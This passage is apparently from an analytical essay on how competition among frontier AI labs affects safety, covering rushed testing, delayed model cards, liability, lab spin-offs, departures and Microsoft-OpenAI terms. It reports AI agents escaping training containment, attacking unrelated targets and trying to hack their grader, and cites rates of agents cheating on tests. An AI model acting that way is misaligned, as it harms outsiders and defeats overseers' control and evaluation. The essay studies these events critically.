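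OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Less time doesn't always mean worse testing, but one person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. A week of testing would miss such capabilities unless the tests had improved a great deal. The sources described constant competitive pressure to hurry, more than a reaction to Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's strongest model at the time, which had come out three weeks before o3.

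Something similar had happened a year earlier. The Washington Post's *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe* (Verma, Tiku and Zakrzewski, 2024) reported that OpenAI's safety staff had squeezed their tests of GPT-4o into a single week to meet a May launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The launch came one day before Google's annual developer conference. Employees complained about the deadline itself, so we can only infer from the timing that Google influenced it.

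In another case, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, himself linked faster releases to competition. A week after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, he welcomed the new competitor on X and promised to "pull up some releases". Six days later OpenAI launched deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, but it did not publish the agent's safety report for more than three weeks. OpenAI said it had tested the agent before the launch. If so, it did not skip the tests, but outsiders could not check the results when the agent launched. It is also unclear whether deep research was one of the releases that Altman brought forward.

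### Launches without a safety report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a lab describes a model's tests and known risks. It published the card about three weeks later. In TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports*, Zeff (2025) quoted Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini. She said the company was launching models more often to keep up with a fast-moving industry. She also said that Google had tested the model but had not published a card because it considered the release experimental. Doshi therefore attributed the faster launches to competition, but not the missing card, although a company that launches models more often has less time to write up each one.

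The delay was longer for Grok 4. xAI released it in July 2025 with no safety report and published a model card in August. An adviser to xAI said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but outsiders couldn't see the results. xAI had entered the field late and was trying to catch up, so the case fits the idea that labs take more risks when they are behind. But no known document or insider account gives that as the reason, and a young company may simply have had fewer people to write reports.

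Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticized xAI that month. They worked for its competitors, so their motives call for some caution, but their employers had mostly met the standard they defended. The card appeared a few weeks later. If the criticism helped produce it, rivalry improved xAI's disclosure as well as hurrying the launch.

The clearest example of a release timed against a rival's provides little evidence about safety. On February 5, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex within minutes of each other. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as highly capable at cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of breaking a new California law by releasing the model without safeguards that OpenAI's own safety framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only for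 models that could also work on their own for long periods.

Both companies must have prepared their launches well before that morning, so neither was reacting to the other's model. The dispute is also about how to read OpenAI's framework, which lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a similarly risky system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI did not use that clause to defend itself, and it might have read its rules the same way even without competitors.

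### Pressure without a particular rival

Investors can push a lab to hurry even when no rival has just done something it must respond to. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, describes OpenAI and Anthropic as under pressure to keep offering better models to justify valuations in the trillions of dollars as they prepare to sell shares. Mills cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years, and argues that the labs must outpace their competitors to profit from that spending. They also have to keep customers from moving to cheaper open-weight models.

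This is evidence about motives, which is easier to find than evidence of decisions that followed from them. But Mills also notes that labs now disclose less about how their leading models reach answers, while promising more outside oversight.

Rivalry is a likely reason for some of that secrecy, since Anthropic restricts access to Claude's reasoning to hinder distillation. But a model's written reasoning can help outside researchers notice when the model is cheating or has misunderstood its instructions. Even a careful lab that hides this reasoning from rivals also hides it from independent researchers, unless it gives them special access.

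### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was developing escaped their training environment and carried out cyberattacks. This became known as the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident (Hugging Face is a company that hosts open models). Amodei writes in his September essay that a large group of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, without being asked to, and tried to hack the system that graded their work. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal.

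Amodei's description of the incident mentions no deadline and no rival's release, although he runs one of OpenAI's main competitors and could easily have blamed the company's haste. He treats the incident as a failure of alignment, meaning that the agents pursued goals their developers had not intended, and he urges every frontier lab to act as if it had been its own. Milder incidents had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic. *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Amodei made the same point at a conference that month, saying it was tempting to attack a competitor as unsafe but more responsible for a company to examine its own record.

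Several labs could share a failure because they train agents in similar ways, even if none of them were in a hurry. Or competition could have led all of them to build powerful agents before they knew how to contain them. Showing that rivalry played a direct part would require evidence that OpenAI knew of a weakness in its controls and delayed fixing it to save time, or that it skipped a check to meet a deadline.

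The indirect explanation is closer to Amodei's general worry. He thinks AI is advancing faster than labs can learn to control it, and that a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He also writes that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, in which labs lower their standards because rivals might lower theirs. But he is describing AI's risks in general, not reporting a finding about OpenAI.

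### One market, very different scores

Some labs' models behave noticeably worse than others', which suggests that competition has not forced every lab down to the same level. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, shows how often AI agents cheated across 25 test scenarios.

| Model | Lab | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
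| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

All five models compete for customers, but the worst cheated almost 80 times as often as the best. Google's two models face the same rivals, yet Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google's line of faster and cheaper models, cheated nearly eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon. Something other than competition must explain most of that gap, perhaps the models' age and size or the care Google took in training each one.

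The figures can't rule out harm from competition, which might raise the rate of cheating at every lab. A comparison among competing labs would miss that, just as the two-player experiment couldn't show how people behave without a rival. The rate of cheating also measures a model's behavior, which is only a rough guide to how much risk its developer chose to take, because a lab could work hard to prevent cheating and fail.

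The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, had a panel of independent experts grade eight AI companies for the December 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*. The panel used 35 indicators, which cover how a company assesses risks, the harm its current models do, its safety framework, its plans for preventing an existential catastrophe, its governance and how much it discloses. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, and Google DeepMind a C. Meta, xAI, Z.AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba each got a D or D-minus. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe.

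The panel relied largely on public documents and the companies' survey answers, so a lab can improve its grade by publishing a good policy, whether or not it follows that policy under pressure. Gray Swan instead tested behavior, a year later and with newer models. The leading labs still generally do better in both assessments than the labs trying to catch up.

That pattern fits the claim that labs take more risk when they are behind. But the leaders also have more money, larger safety teams, and more attention from governments and the press. Researchers could try to separate these explanations by following a single lab as it gained or lost ground, to see whether its testing and disclosure changed with its position.

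### Whether customers punish unsafe models

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in a post on X on September 15 that competition makes labs safer (Zuckerberg, 2026). People won't use agents that fail to do what they ask, he wrote, so labs already have a strong incentive to align their models, and "any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind." He expects trust and alignment to become the abilities that most distinguish one agent from another.

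Zuckerberg's post came a few days after a former Anthropic researcher accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", and after Amodei proposed that the labs slow down together. The Associated Press reported in *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (ABC News, 2026) that Altman and Elon Musk quickly supported that proposal. Zuckerberg instead wrote that every lab could already move at whatever pace safety required.

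His example was Muse, an AI agent that Meta had held back for several months to make it safer and more secure. He pointed out that Meta hadn't first asked other labs to do the same. Meta trails the leading labs, so the race should have made it hurry. If it delayed Muse for the reason he gives, a lab that was behind gave up time for safety without any promise from its rivals. However, outsiders know the reason only from Meta, and companies also delay products that don't work well enough. His argument is also most convincing for products like Muse that act on behalf of consumers, because customers notice quickly when an agent does something wrong.

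Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, made a similar case at the conference where Amodei spoke. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, he said a company should pause if it finds its product is unsafe, but should otherwise "run as fast as they can". He called the choice between speed and safety a false one. Nvidia sells chips to companies that are racing, so it would lose business if they slowed down.

Customers can reward safety only if they can see it. Until Gray Swan launched its tracker, buyers had no easy way to compare how often these agents cheat. If Zuckerberg is right, models that cheat often should now lose business or improve, which anyone can check over the next year. But a cheap model that cheats often may keep its customers if they use it for simple tasks and verify the results.

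Customers would miss other dangers even if they had perfect information about the products on sale. OpenAI's agents escaped during training, before any customer could have refused to buy them, and they targeted outsiders. If an agent does what its user wants but harms someone else, the user may have no reason to switch to a competitor. A company that uses its best model mainly for its own research has no customers for that model.

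In *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom*, Yank-Jacobs (2026) is skeptical of Zuckerberg's argument because of his record, accusing him of having spent the 2010s intensifying political extremism and addicting teenagers to social media with little thought for the consequences. If that charge is fair, Meta's history is a counterexample to Zuckerberg's argument, since its products kept attracting users while they did harm. That history suggests that popularity is a poor test of safety, although an attack on Zuckerberg's motives doesn't refute his point about incentives.

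### Whether courts can do the rest

Zuckerberg also argued that labs face "significant liability" if their models cause harm. Liability would cover the people whom the market neglects, because victims can sue even if they weren't customers. In principle, it could also make a lab consider all of the danger it creates instead of only its own share.

The US government relies heavily on the same idea. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the companies, "We cannot absolve you of responsibility" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead on AI, think existing liability law would work better than new rules. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, more bluntly told the industry to regulate itself or get sued (Herrera, 2026,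 *Salesforce's Marc Benioff to AI industry*).

Legal experts are less confident. Eastland reports that they doubt whether current cybersecurity and product liability laws are strong enough. Courts have decided few cases about damage caused by AI agents, so nobody knows how careful a developer has to be. An agent's behavior depends on both the company that built it and the customer who instructed it, and each can blame the other. In October, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, a new federal task force warned labs to report incidents immediately, but it did not specify what would happen to a company that didn't.

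The earlier formula gives a rough idea of how strong liability would have to be. A lab that rushes alone gets 3 + *vL* + *K* − *c*, where *c* is its own share of the added danger. With the same invented values (*v* = 0.25, *L* = 6 and *K* = 0.5), this is 5 − *c*. Joint care is worth 3, so rushing is the worse choice only when *c* is above 2. The lab's original share was 1, so liability would have to more than double it. A small chance of a modest fine wouldn't be enough, but regular, expensive judgments could be.

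Liability is a limited deterrent to the worst disasters because a lab can't pay more than it owns, and better laws can't easily change that. Suppose a lab worth $1 trillion takes a 1 percent risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the lab's own expected loss is at most $10 billion, so it has reason to ignore nine tenths of the danger. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Requiring insurance would help, but only up to the amount insurers were willing to cover. No court could collect damages after a catastrophe that killed everyone, so liability deters smaller harms better than it deters the shared hazard that worries people most about the race.

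A lawsuit also comes after the damage. In his November essay, Amodei proposed laws that would require risk assessments, tests and audits beforehand. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, summarized his message as a warning not to trust big tech to regulate itself.

Amodei still agrees with part of Zuckerberg's view. He thinks responsible practices attract recruits very strongly, and sometimes attract customers too. But he also calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real". The two men disagree about whether the pressure toward safety is strong enough without new laws.

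The positions of Anthropic's and Meta's chief executives each suit their own company. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that an unrestrained contest for market share and investors' money is likely to lead to the worst outcomes. He also points out that Anthropic was winning that contest when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Meta was behind, and a limit on how fast all labs could move would have made it harder for Meta to catch up.

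## What happens when staff leave to found a rival lab?

People who leave to start a rival lab take knowledge with them and add to the competition, and the evidence for both effects is fairly clear. Several founders also hoped that a better-run rival would make the whole industry safer, but it is much harder to show that this has happened.

### Who left whom, and why

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that almost nothing could stop humanity from developing AI. If so, he thought, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, with a nonprofit holding the technology on the world's behalf. Altman and Musk announced OpenAI that December.

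These emails, which became public through Musk's later legal fight with OpenAI, mention DeepMind repeatedly. In February 2016 Musk wanted to raise OpenAI's pay offers because he thought that without the best people it would "get whipped by Deepmind". In 2017 the founders were negotiating over a for-profit company, which Musk wanted to control. Ilya Sutskever, writing for himself and his cofounder Greg Brockman, reminded him that they all feared an "AGI dictatorship" under Hassabis. He argued that it made no sense to build a company in which Musk could become the dictator instead. Musk left the board in February 2018.

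The founders evidently believed that the race to AGI was close to zero-sum and that whoever built it first might rule everyone else, so they entered the race themselves. Fear of a single winner leads to more competitors when each group trusts only itself with AGI.

| Lab | Launch | Founders | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2015 | Altman, Musk, Brockman, Sutskever (from Google) and others | AI that benefits everyone |
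| Anthropic | 2021 | Dario and Daniela Amodei and colleagues, from OpenAI | Safer AI, and an example to other labs |
| xAI | July 2023 | Musk, with researchers from DeepMind, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft | AI that seeks the truth about the universe |
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | Sutskever, from OpenAI, and two others | A safe superintelligence, with no products before it |
| Thinking Machines Lab | February 2025 | Mira Murati and colleagues, mostly from OpenAI | AI that people can understand and adapt |
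| Periodic Labs | September 2025 | Liam Fedus, from OpenAI, and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, from Google DeepMind | AI that makes discoveries through physical experiments |
| AMI Labs | Late 2025 | Yann LeCun, from Meta | AI that learns how the physical world works |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Early 2026 | David Silver, from Google DeepMind | AI that learns from its own experience, not from human data |

Founders who worried about AI's dangers still moved quickly. Musk registered xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter asking labs to pause training their largest models for six months. Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, half a year after he joined the board's failed attempt to remove Altman. His new company promised to shield its work from commercial pressure but also planned to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead. The newest founders in the table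 left mostly for technical reasons. LeCun, for example, thinks language models alone won't lead to human-level intelligence.

Musk sued too late for his case to test whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding promise. He accused Altman and Brockman of enriching themselves by "stealing a charity". According to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, he sought hundreds of billions of dollars from OpenAI's leaders and its partner Microsoft. He also wanted the court to remove Altman from the board and end OpenAI's for-profit status.

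In May 2026 the jury rejected every claim because Musk had sued too late. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) explains that the jurors answered only questions about the time limit and did not rule on the allegations. The cutoff dates ran from August 2021 to August 2022, depending on the claim. The American Bazaar quotes Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers as saying that substantial evidence supported the jury's finding and that she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot". Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. Unless he wins there, OpenAI keeps its structure, and no court will have decided whether it betrayed its donors' trust.

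The emails are good evidence of what the founders thought, because they wrote them to one another at the time. But Musk and OpenAI each chose which ones to publish, so the selection may favor either side.

### What the founders take with them

Anthropic's founders included Tom Brown, lead author of the paper that introduced GPT-3, and Jared Kaplan, lead author of a 2020 paper showing that language models improve predictably with size, data and compute. By the end of 2021, Anthropic had published research on its own 52-billion-parameter model. xAI presented its first Grok model in November 2023, four months after the company's public launch. Few teams could have built such models so quickly without having trained large models elsewhere. Experience was only part of the reason, because both companies also had a great deal of money and could draw on a large body of published research.

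California courts generally refuse to enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so companies have to rely on trade secret law to protect their knowledge, and that protection is fairly incomplete. xAI accused OpenAI of getting a former xAI engineer to steal its secrets. In June 2026, a federal judge dismissed the case for the second time. The judge did so because xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced any theft, according to the South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI then asked for $1 million in legal fees, days after Apple had sued OpenAI over Apple's trade secrets.

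Lawsuits like these suggest that companies think departing staff carry something valuable, though companies may also sue to annoy a rival. We can't tell from the lawsuits how much knowledge moves legally, because people are allowed to use their general skill and experience wherever they go.

Staff also move between the new labs and sometimes return to the company they left, which can then benefit from their experience elsewhere. John Schulman, another OpenAI cofounder, left for Anthropic in August 2024 and had moved to Thinking Machines by February 2025. In January 2026, two of Thinking Machines' founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, went back to OpenAI.

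Staff who move between labs also take safety knowledge with them. Tomek Korbak worked on alignment techniques at Anthropic, then joined OpenAI and helped write its safety strategy, according to Korbak, Wang and Balesni in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Because safety knowledge can spread this way without anyone founding a company, spreading it is, on its own, a weak reason to start another frontier lab.

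### One more lab in the race

OpenAI's founders wanted to keep Google from getting to AGI first, but their company led Google to move faster. Google already had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, which it had kept from general release. Within weeks of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, Google's management declared a "code red", and in April 2023 Google merged its two main AI labs into Google DeepMind. Without OpenAI, some other startup might have provoked Google a year or two later.

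Anthropic then did much the same to OpenAI. By Pejic's figures, it now earns considerably more than OpenAI, so a lab founded out of concern for safety has become OpenAI's strongest commercial rival. In Gan's model, adding a fourth lab raises the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 81 percent, which gives some idea of why another competitor could matter.

If Amodei's group had stayed, OpenAI might have had a longer lead and less reason to rush. It might also have used those people to go faster, with no rival close enough to challenge its decisions. The founders' fear of a single dominant lab had some basis, and a model that counts only accidents leaves out a second lab's role in preventing that dominance.

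Founding a lab also changes the founders' incentives. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, quotes Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic and was speaking for himself. Marks said companies keep building partly because of commercial pressure and partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors. Altman reasoned in almost the same way about Google in 2015. Every lab can make this argument, but it can't be true of all of them.

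### Amodei's case for a race to the top

Dario Amodei argues that Anthropic's existence makes AI safer anyway, through what he calls the race to the top. In his November essay, he starts from the claim that the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can inspect them, and whether they hold them back when something looks wrong. A lab that does these things well can lower the risk from its own models, and from other labs' models if those labs copy it.

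He expects other labs to copy Anthropic for three reasons. They can use the safety techniques it publishes. Good practices attract talented people, so competitors have to match those practices to keep such people. Detailed public analysis of the risks helps governments and voters oversee the industry. He adds that the race to the top doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

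The argument depends heavily on what recruits tell the companies they turn down. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, he writes, and many joined because of a particular practice. After a few of them give that practice as their reason, other companies take more interest in it, and press coverage can have a similar effect. He compares this to Adam Smith's invisible hand, because a lab only has to want the same researchers, without agreeing to anything or even caring about safety.

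Amodei's claim seems plausible because AI labs compete for a small number of very valuable people, many of whom are already rich. A better policy might attract them when another million dollars wouldn't. But Amodei benefits from the claim he is making, and a lab can become interested in a practice without adopting it. Anthropic could make the claim much easier to check by publishing which practices its recruits named, and when, so that outsiders could see whether other labs changed course afterward.

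Amodei also grants the main objection, writing that a leading company does more to pull others upward, "but being ahead also accelerates the field." He says the strategy still works from behind, though less powerfully, and that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a large part of its lead to stay true to its mission.

If a careful new lab speeds up the race, its rivals have to copy enough of its caution to make up for the acceleration. Suppose three labs each create 10 units of danger, for a total of 30. A careful fourth lab arrives and creates only 5, but the extra competition pushes the others up to 11 each, bringing the total to 38. To get back to 30, the newcomer's example has to cut its rivals' danger from 33 to 25, or by about a quarter. If the newcomer takes the lead and the others rush harder, up to 13 each, the cut has to be more than a third. These numbers are invented,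 but even if the newcomer created no danger at all, its rivals would have to improve by enough to cancel out their extra haste.

### Would safety policies have spread anyway?

Published safety policies are the best test, because they spread between labs and their dates are public. Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, listing dangerous abilities it would test for and the safeguards it would need before going further. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Meta and xAI published theirs in February 2025, xAI's as a draft.

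That order fits Amodei's theory well. Anthropic went first, and the labs that compete with it most directly for researchers went next.

However, others were pushing for the same thing. METR, then called ARC Evals, had helped to develop the idea and was promoting it to labs. The British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. Google DeepMind published its framework only days before the next summit, in Seoul, where 16 companies promised to publish such policies in time for a third summit in France. Meta published its own a week before the French summit began. Since January 2026, a California law has required large developers to publish a framework, regardless of pressure from recruits.

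Competition with Anthropic is a reasonable explanation for OpenAI's quick response, while government deadlines better explain the later adoptions. The policies would probably have spread without Anthropic, but perhaps a year later and in a vaguer form. A working example also helps governments, because a company can't easily call a rule impossible when a competitor already follows it.

Embedded evaluators may be spreading to other labs in the same way. Amodei says that Anthropic committed to them on its own, and that the accord labs signed at the White House recommended similar steps for the rest. Again, it is hard to say whether Anthropic's example or the government's push had more effect.

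Publishing a policy also doesn't make a lab safe. Two years after the first of these policies appeared, the *AI Safety Index* gave no company better than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. Labs can also weaken their policies. Anthropic has removed a pledge to halt development if it failed to control its models' risks, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). If a leading lab's promises put pressure on other labs to make the same ones, withdrawing a promise removes that pressure.

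### A race run in both directions

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic races to superintelligence to gain influence, which makes other labs race too, while also setting a safety standard that they then match. This could be worthwhile if the standard were high enough, but he thinks it is "still woefully inadequate", so the gain in safety is too small to justify speeding up the other labs. Since Amodei accepts that a lab can set an example from second place, Mowshowitz also sees less need for Anthropic to be first.

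He has some support from inside Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, wrote in September that the company was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Hubinger also put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. If Hubinger is right about the missing plan, a lab could perfectly copy Anthropic, the leading example of caution, and still be unprepared for the hardest problem.

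The copying is still useful because better tests and safeguards also reduce the harm current models can do, and agents have already attacked real companies. But the objection is strong for superintelligence, the danger Anthropic's founders most wanted to prevent.

Mowshowitz has a smaller doubt about recruiting. Anthropic candidates need to show that they fit its culture, so they may name a safety practice because they think Anthropic would like to hear it. Other companies then overestimate how much researchers care about such practices. He still thinks the effects are usually good.

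Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, is more hopeful about what a frontier lab can do. He told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that AI development isn't a prisoner's dilemma in which everyone wants to slow down but feels forced to race. If many competitors want to go fast, they would do so with or without Anthropic, so its contribution to the speed matters less. Karnofsky hopes for safety measures that are easy enough for other companies to adopt. If a lab finds a way to make agents safer with almost no added burden, it doesn't have to rely on its rivals' concern for safety, or on the people they recruit, to get the measure adopted. This helps less with more burdensome precautions, and slowing down is about the most burdensome of all.

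Everyone in this argument accepts that Anthropic speeds up the field to some extent, but they disagree about how much slower the other labs would be without it. Amodei treats powerful AI as something many companies can build, in which case one more careful company speeds it up only a little. If Anthropic's pressure on OpenAI and Google speeds them up by many months, as its revenue might suggest, the example it sets would have to do a lot of good to make up for the lost time.

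### Leaving without founding a lab

Some who left in 2026 did not want to add another competitor. Jacob Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, the stage when a model acquires most of its abilities, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He quit in September and left the industry. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces his resignation note, in which he wrote that many at OpenAI hadn't grasped what was at stake. He wrote that Anthropic's staff had, but that they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no one else would act responsibly. Coxon called this a "hubristic gamble" that a private company shouldn't be making.

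Coxon's resignation note got far more attention than most do. Hubinger and Marks publicly agreed with parts of it while keeping their jobs. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public interest in AI risk over the following days. Chief executives called for a slowdown in the same week, and news of the Hugging Face attack was still fresh, so his resignation doesn't explain the whole surge. Still, he probably moved public opinion more by quitting than he could have by staying.

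David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, reports that OpenAI's former safety lead called for releases with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning", which is roughly the opposite of testing for a week before a launch.

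Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for the evaluator METR instead of founding a rival lab. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he argues that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. He doubts that the public will ever demand restraint while the frontier is "invisible to everyone outside the companies". Like the founder of a new lab, someone who moves to an evaluator takes inside knowledge along, but doesn't use it to train a competing model. METR has since assessed Anthropic from the inside, and it can put pressure on several labs at once. But it has no product to sell and gets only the access that labs or governments give it.

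On October 8 the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio asked safety-minded researchers at all the frontier companies to leave. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) he argues that safety work there isn't slowing the race enough, and that it loses out when it conflicts with shipping the next model. He writes that each American company claims only it would use the technology morally, and he believes none of them is ready to build it safely.

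Bengio wants some of these people to join LawZero, a nonprofit he founded in 2025 to develop AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. So he has a stake in the answer, as Amodei does. LawZero has no shareholders to put pressure on it. But it is building AI too, and if its systems ever approached the frontier, Bengio would face the tension Amodei describes.

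The usual reply is that the labs will go on without the people who leave, and will be less careful. Bengio himself accepts that there are "real reasons to continue", since insiders have far more information and resources than the public. Benton reports that many of his former colleagues think less conscientious people would take their places. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, moved to Anthropic in November 2025 to help shape Claude's character. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he discusses the case for safety-focused people working at such companies, and he joined despite thinking that Anthropic itself has a serious chance of playing a part in human extinction.

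The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the members who care most about an organization's decline, and who would complain about it most effectively, are often the first to leave.

OpenAI offers a partial test of whether safety researchers do more good by staying. In 2023 it set up a "superalignment" team under Sutskever and Jan Leike and promised it a fifth of the computing power it had then secured. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days. The timing suggests that their leaving weakened safety work there, but the decline may have caused the departures, since Leike said that safety had already "taken a backseat to shiny products". He also went straight to Anthropic to do similar work, so his move hurt safety research overall less than it hurt OpenAI's.

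Staff who stay are also limited in how much they can change a lab. New York magazine interviewed eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. According to a summary by the Chinese outlet Huxiu (2026), a common complaint was that leaders listened carefully, promised changes and didn't make them. OpenAI also fired three safety staff, Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. By their own account, Korbak and colleagues acted within the norms of the time and were not behind a leak to the press. They also say their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to speak. Insiders can't do much to restrain a lab if they no longer know which objections could get them fired.

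The person's role at the lab also matters. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* advises against working at any frontier lab, on the grounds that these companies mainly speed up progress in capability. That is a good argument for someone like Coxon, whose departure slightly reduced the effort going into making models stronger, but it is weaker for a safety researcher. If Bengio's readers leave and Coxon's former colleagues stay, the labs will do as much capability work as before with fewer people working on safety.

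Nolan reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter in July asking for tools to slow automated AI development. A lab could replace any one of them fairly easily, but it couldn't ignore the loss of several hundred researchers to competitors or other industries. This gives the remaining staff some bargaining power if they are willing to leave.

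## Do partnerships and cross-investment make rivals' interests less opposed?

Partnerships and cross-investment make rivals' interests only slightly less opposed at the current size of the shareholdings, and the same deals fund much of the race. Microsoft owns a large part of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google own parts of Anthropic, while all three also build their own AI models. A company that loses business to a lab it partly owns recovers some of the loss through its share of the lab.

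### What a stake in a rival changes

Suppose a company competes with a lab for a prize worth 100 and also owns 14 percent of that lab. Without the stake, the company would get 100 by winning and nothing by losing. With the stake, it would still get 14 if the lab won, so the gain from winning falls from 100 to 86, and the company has less reason to take a risk to win.

In Armstrong's model, a 14 percent stake in the lab lowers the company's enmity, meaning how much it minds a rival's safe victory, from 1 to 0.86. If the lab is ahead by 0.2, it has to cut its safety to 0.2 to stay in front when the company owns none of it, but only to 0.23 when the company owns 14 percent. The risk of disaster therefore falls from 80 to 77 percent. The stake makes no difference if the company is ahead, because the lab owns nothing in the company and still gets nothing by losing.

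If each lab owned 14 percent of the other, the winner would keep 86 percent of the prize and the loser would get 14 percent, so each would get 72 percentage points more by winning than by losing. That difference would disappear only if each owned half of the other.

A stake also gives its owner more to lose in a catastrophe. Gan doesn't consider stakes, but if we redo his calculation for a lab that owns 14 percent of one rival, the lab's hurdle for a month's delay falls from 8.25 percent to about 6.8 percent, mostly because the lab has more wealth at risk. That is still far above the 0.25 percent hurdle under a common rule.

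### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft first invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 (Edwards, 2025, *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement*). By the end of 2025 it had committed $13 billion and paid $11.7 billion of it, according to Game Industry Library's (2026) summary of Microsoft's accounts. Microsoft also supplied the data centers, and in return it got exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology.

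Unusually, those rights did not extend to AGI. Fortune (2025) notes that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. The Information reported in December 2024 that the companies had also privately agreed to define AGI as systems able to earn about $100 billion in profits.

The AGI clause gave Microsoft and OpenAI opposing interests in AGI, where the potential gains were largest. Microsoft shared in OpenAI's success up to AGI but could lose access to whatever came after it. OpenAI therefore had a reason to declare AGI early, while Microsoft had a reason to dispute the declaration and to want an AGI of its own, which its contract kept it from pursuing.

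The two companies have since rewritten the deal twice.

| Term | Before October 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models | Exclusive, AGI excluded | Exclusive until AGI, and through 2032 even after AGI | Non-exclusive, through 2032 |
| Who decides whether OpenAI has reached AGI | OpenAI | OpenAI, with an independent panel to verify it | No longer affects payments |
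| Share of OpenAI's revenue that goes to Microsoft | 20 percent | 20 percent until the panel verifies AGI | 20 percent through 2030, up to a cap |
| Microsoft's own pursuit of AGI | Restricted | Allowed, alone or with others | Allowed |
| Where OpenAI can sell its products | Mostly on Microsoft's cloud | Some products on any cloud | Any cloud, but Microsoft's first |

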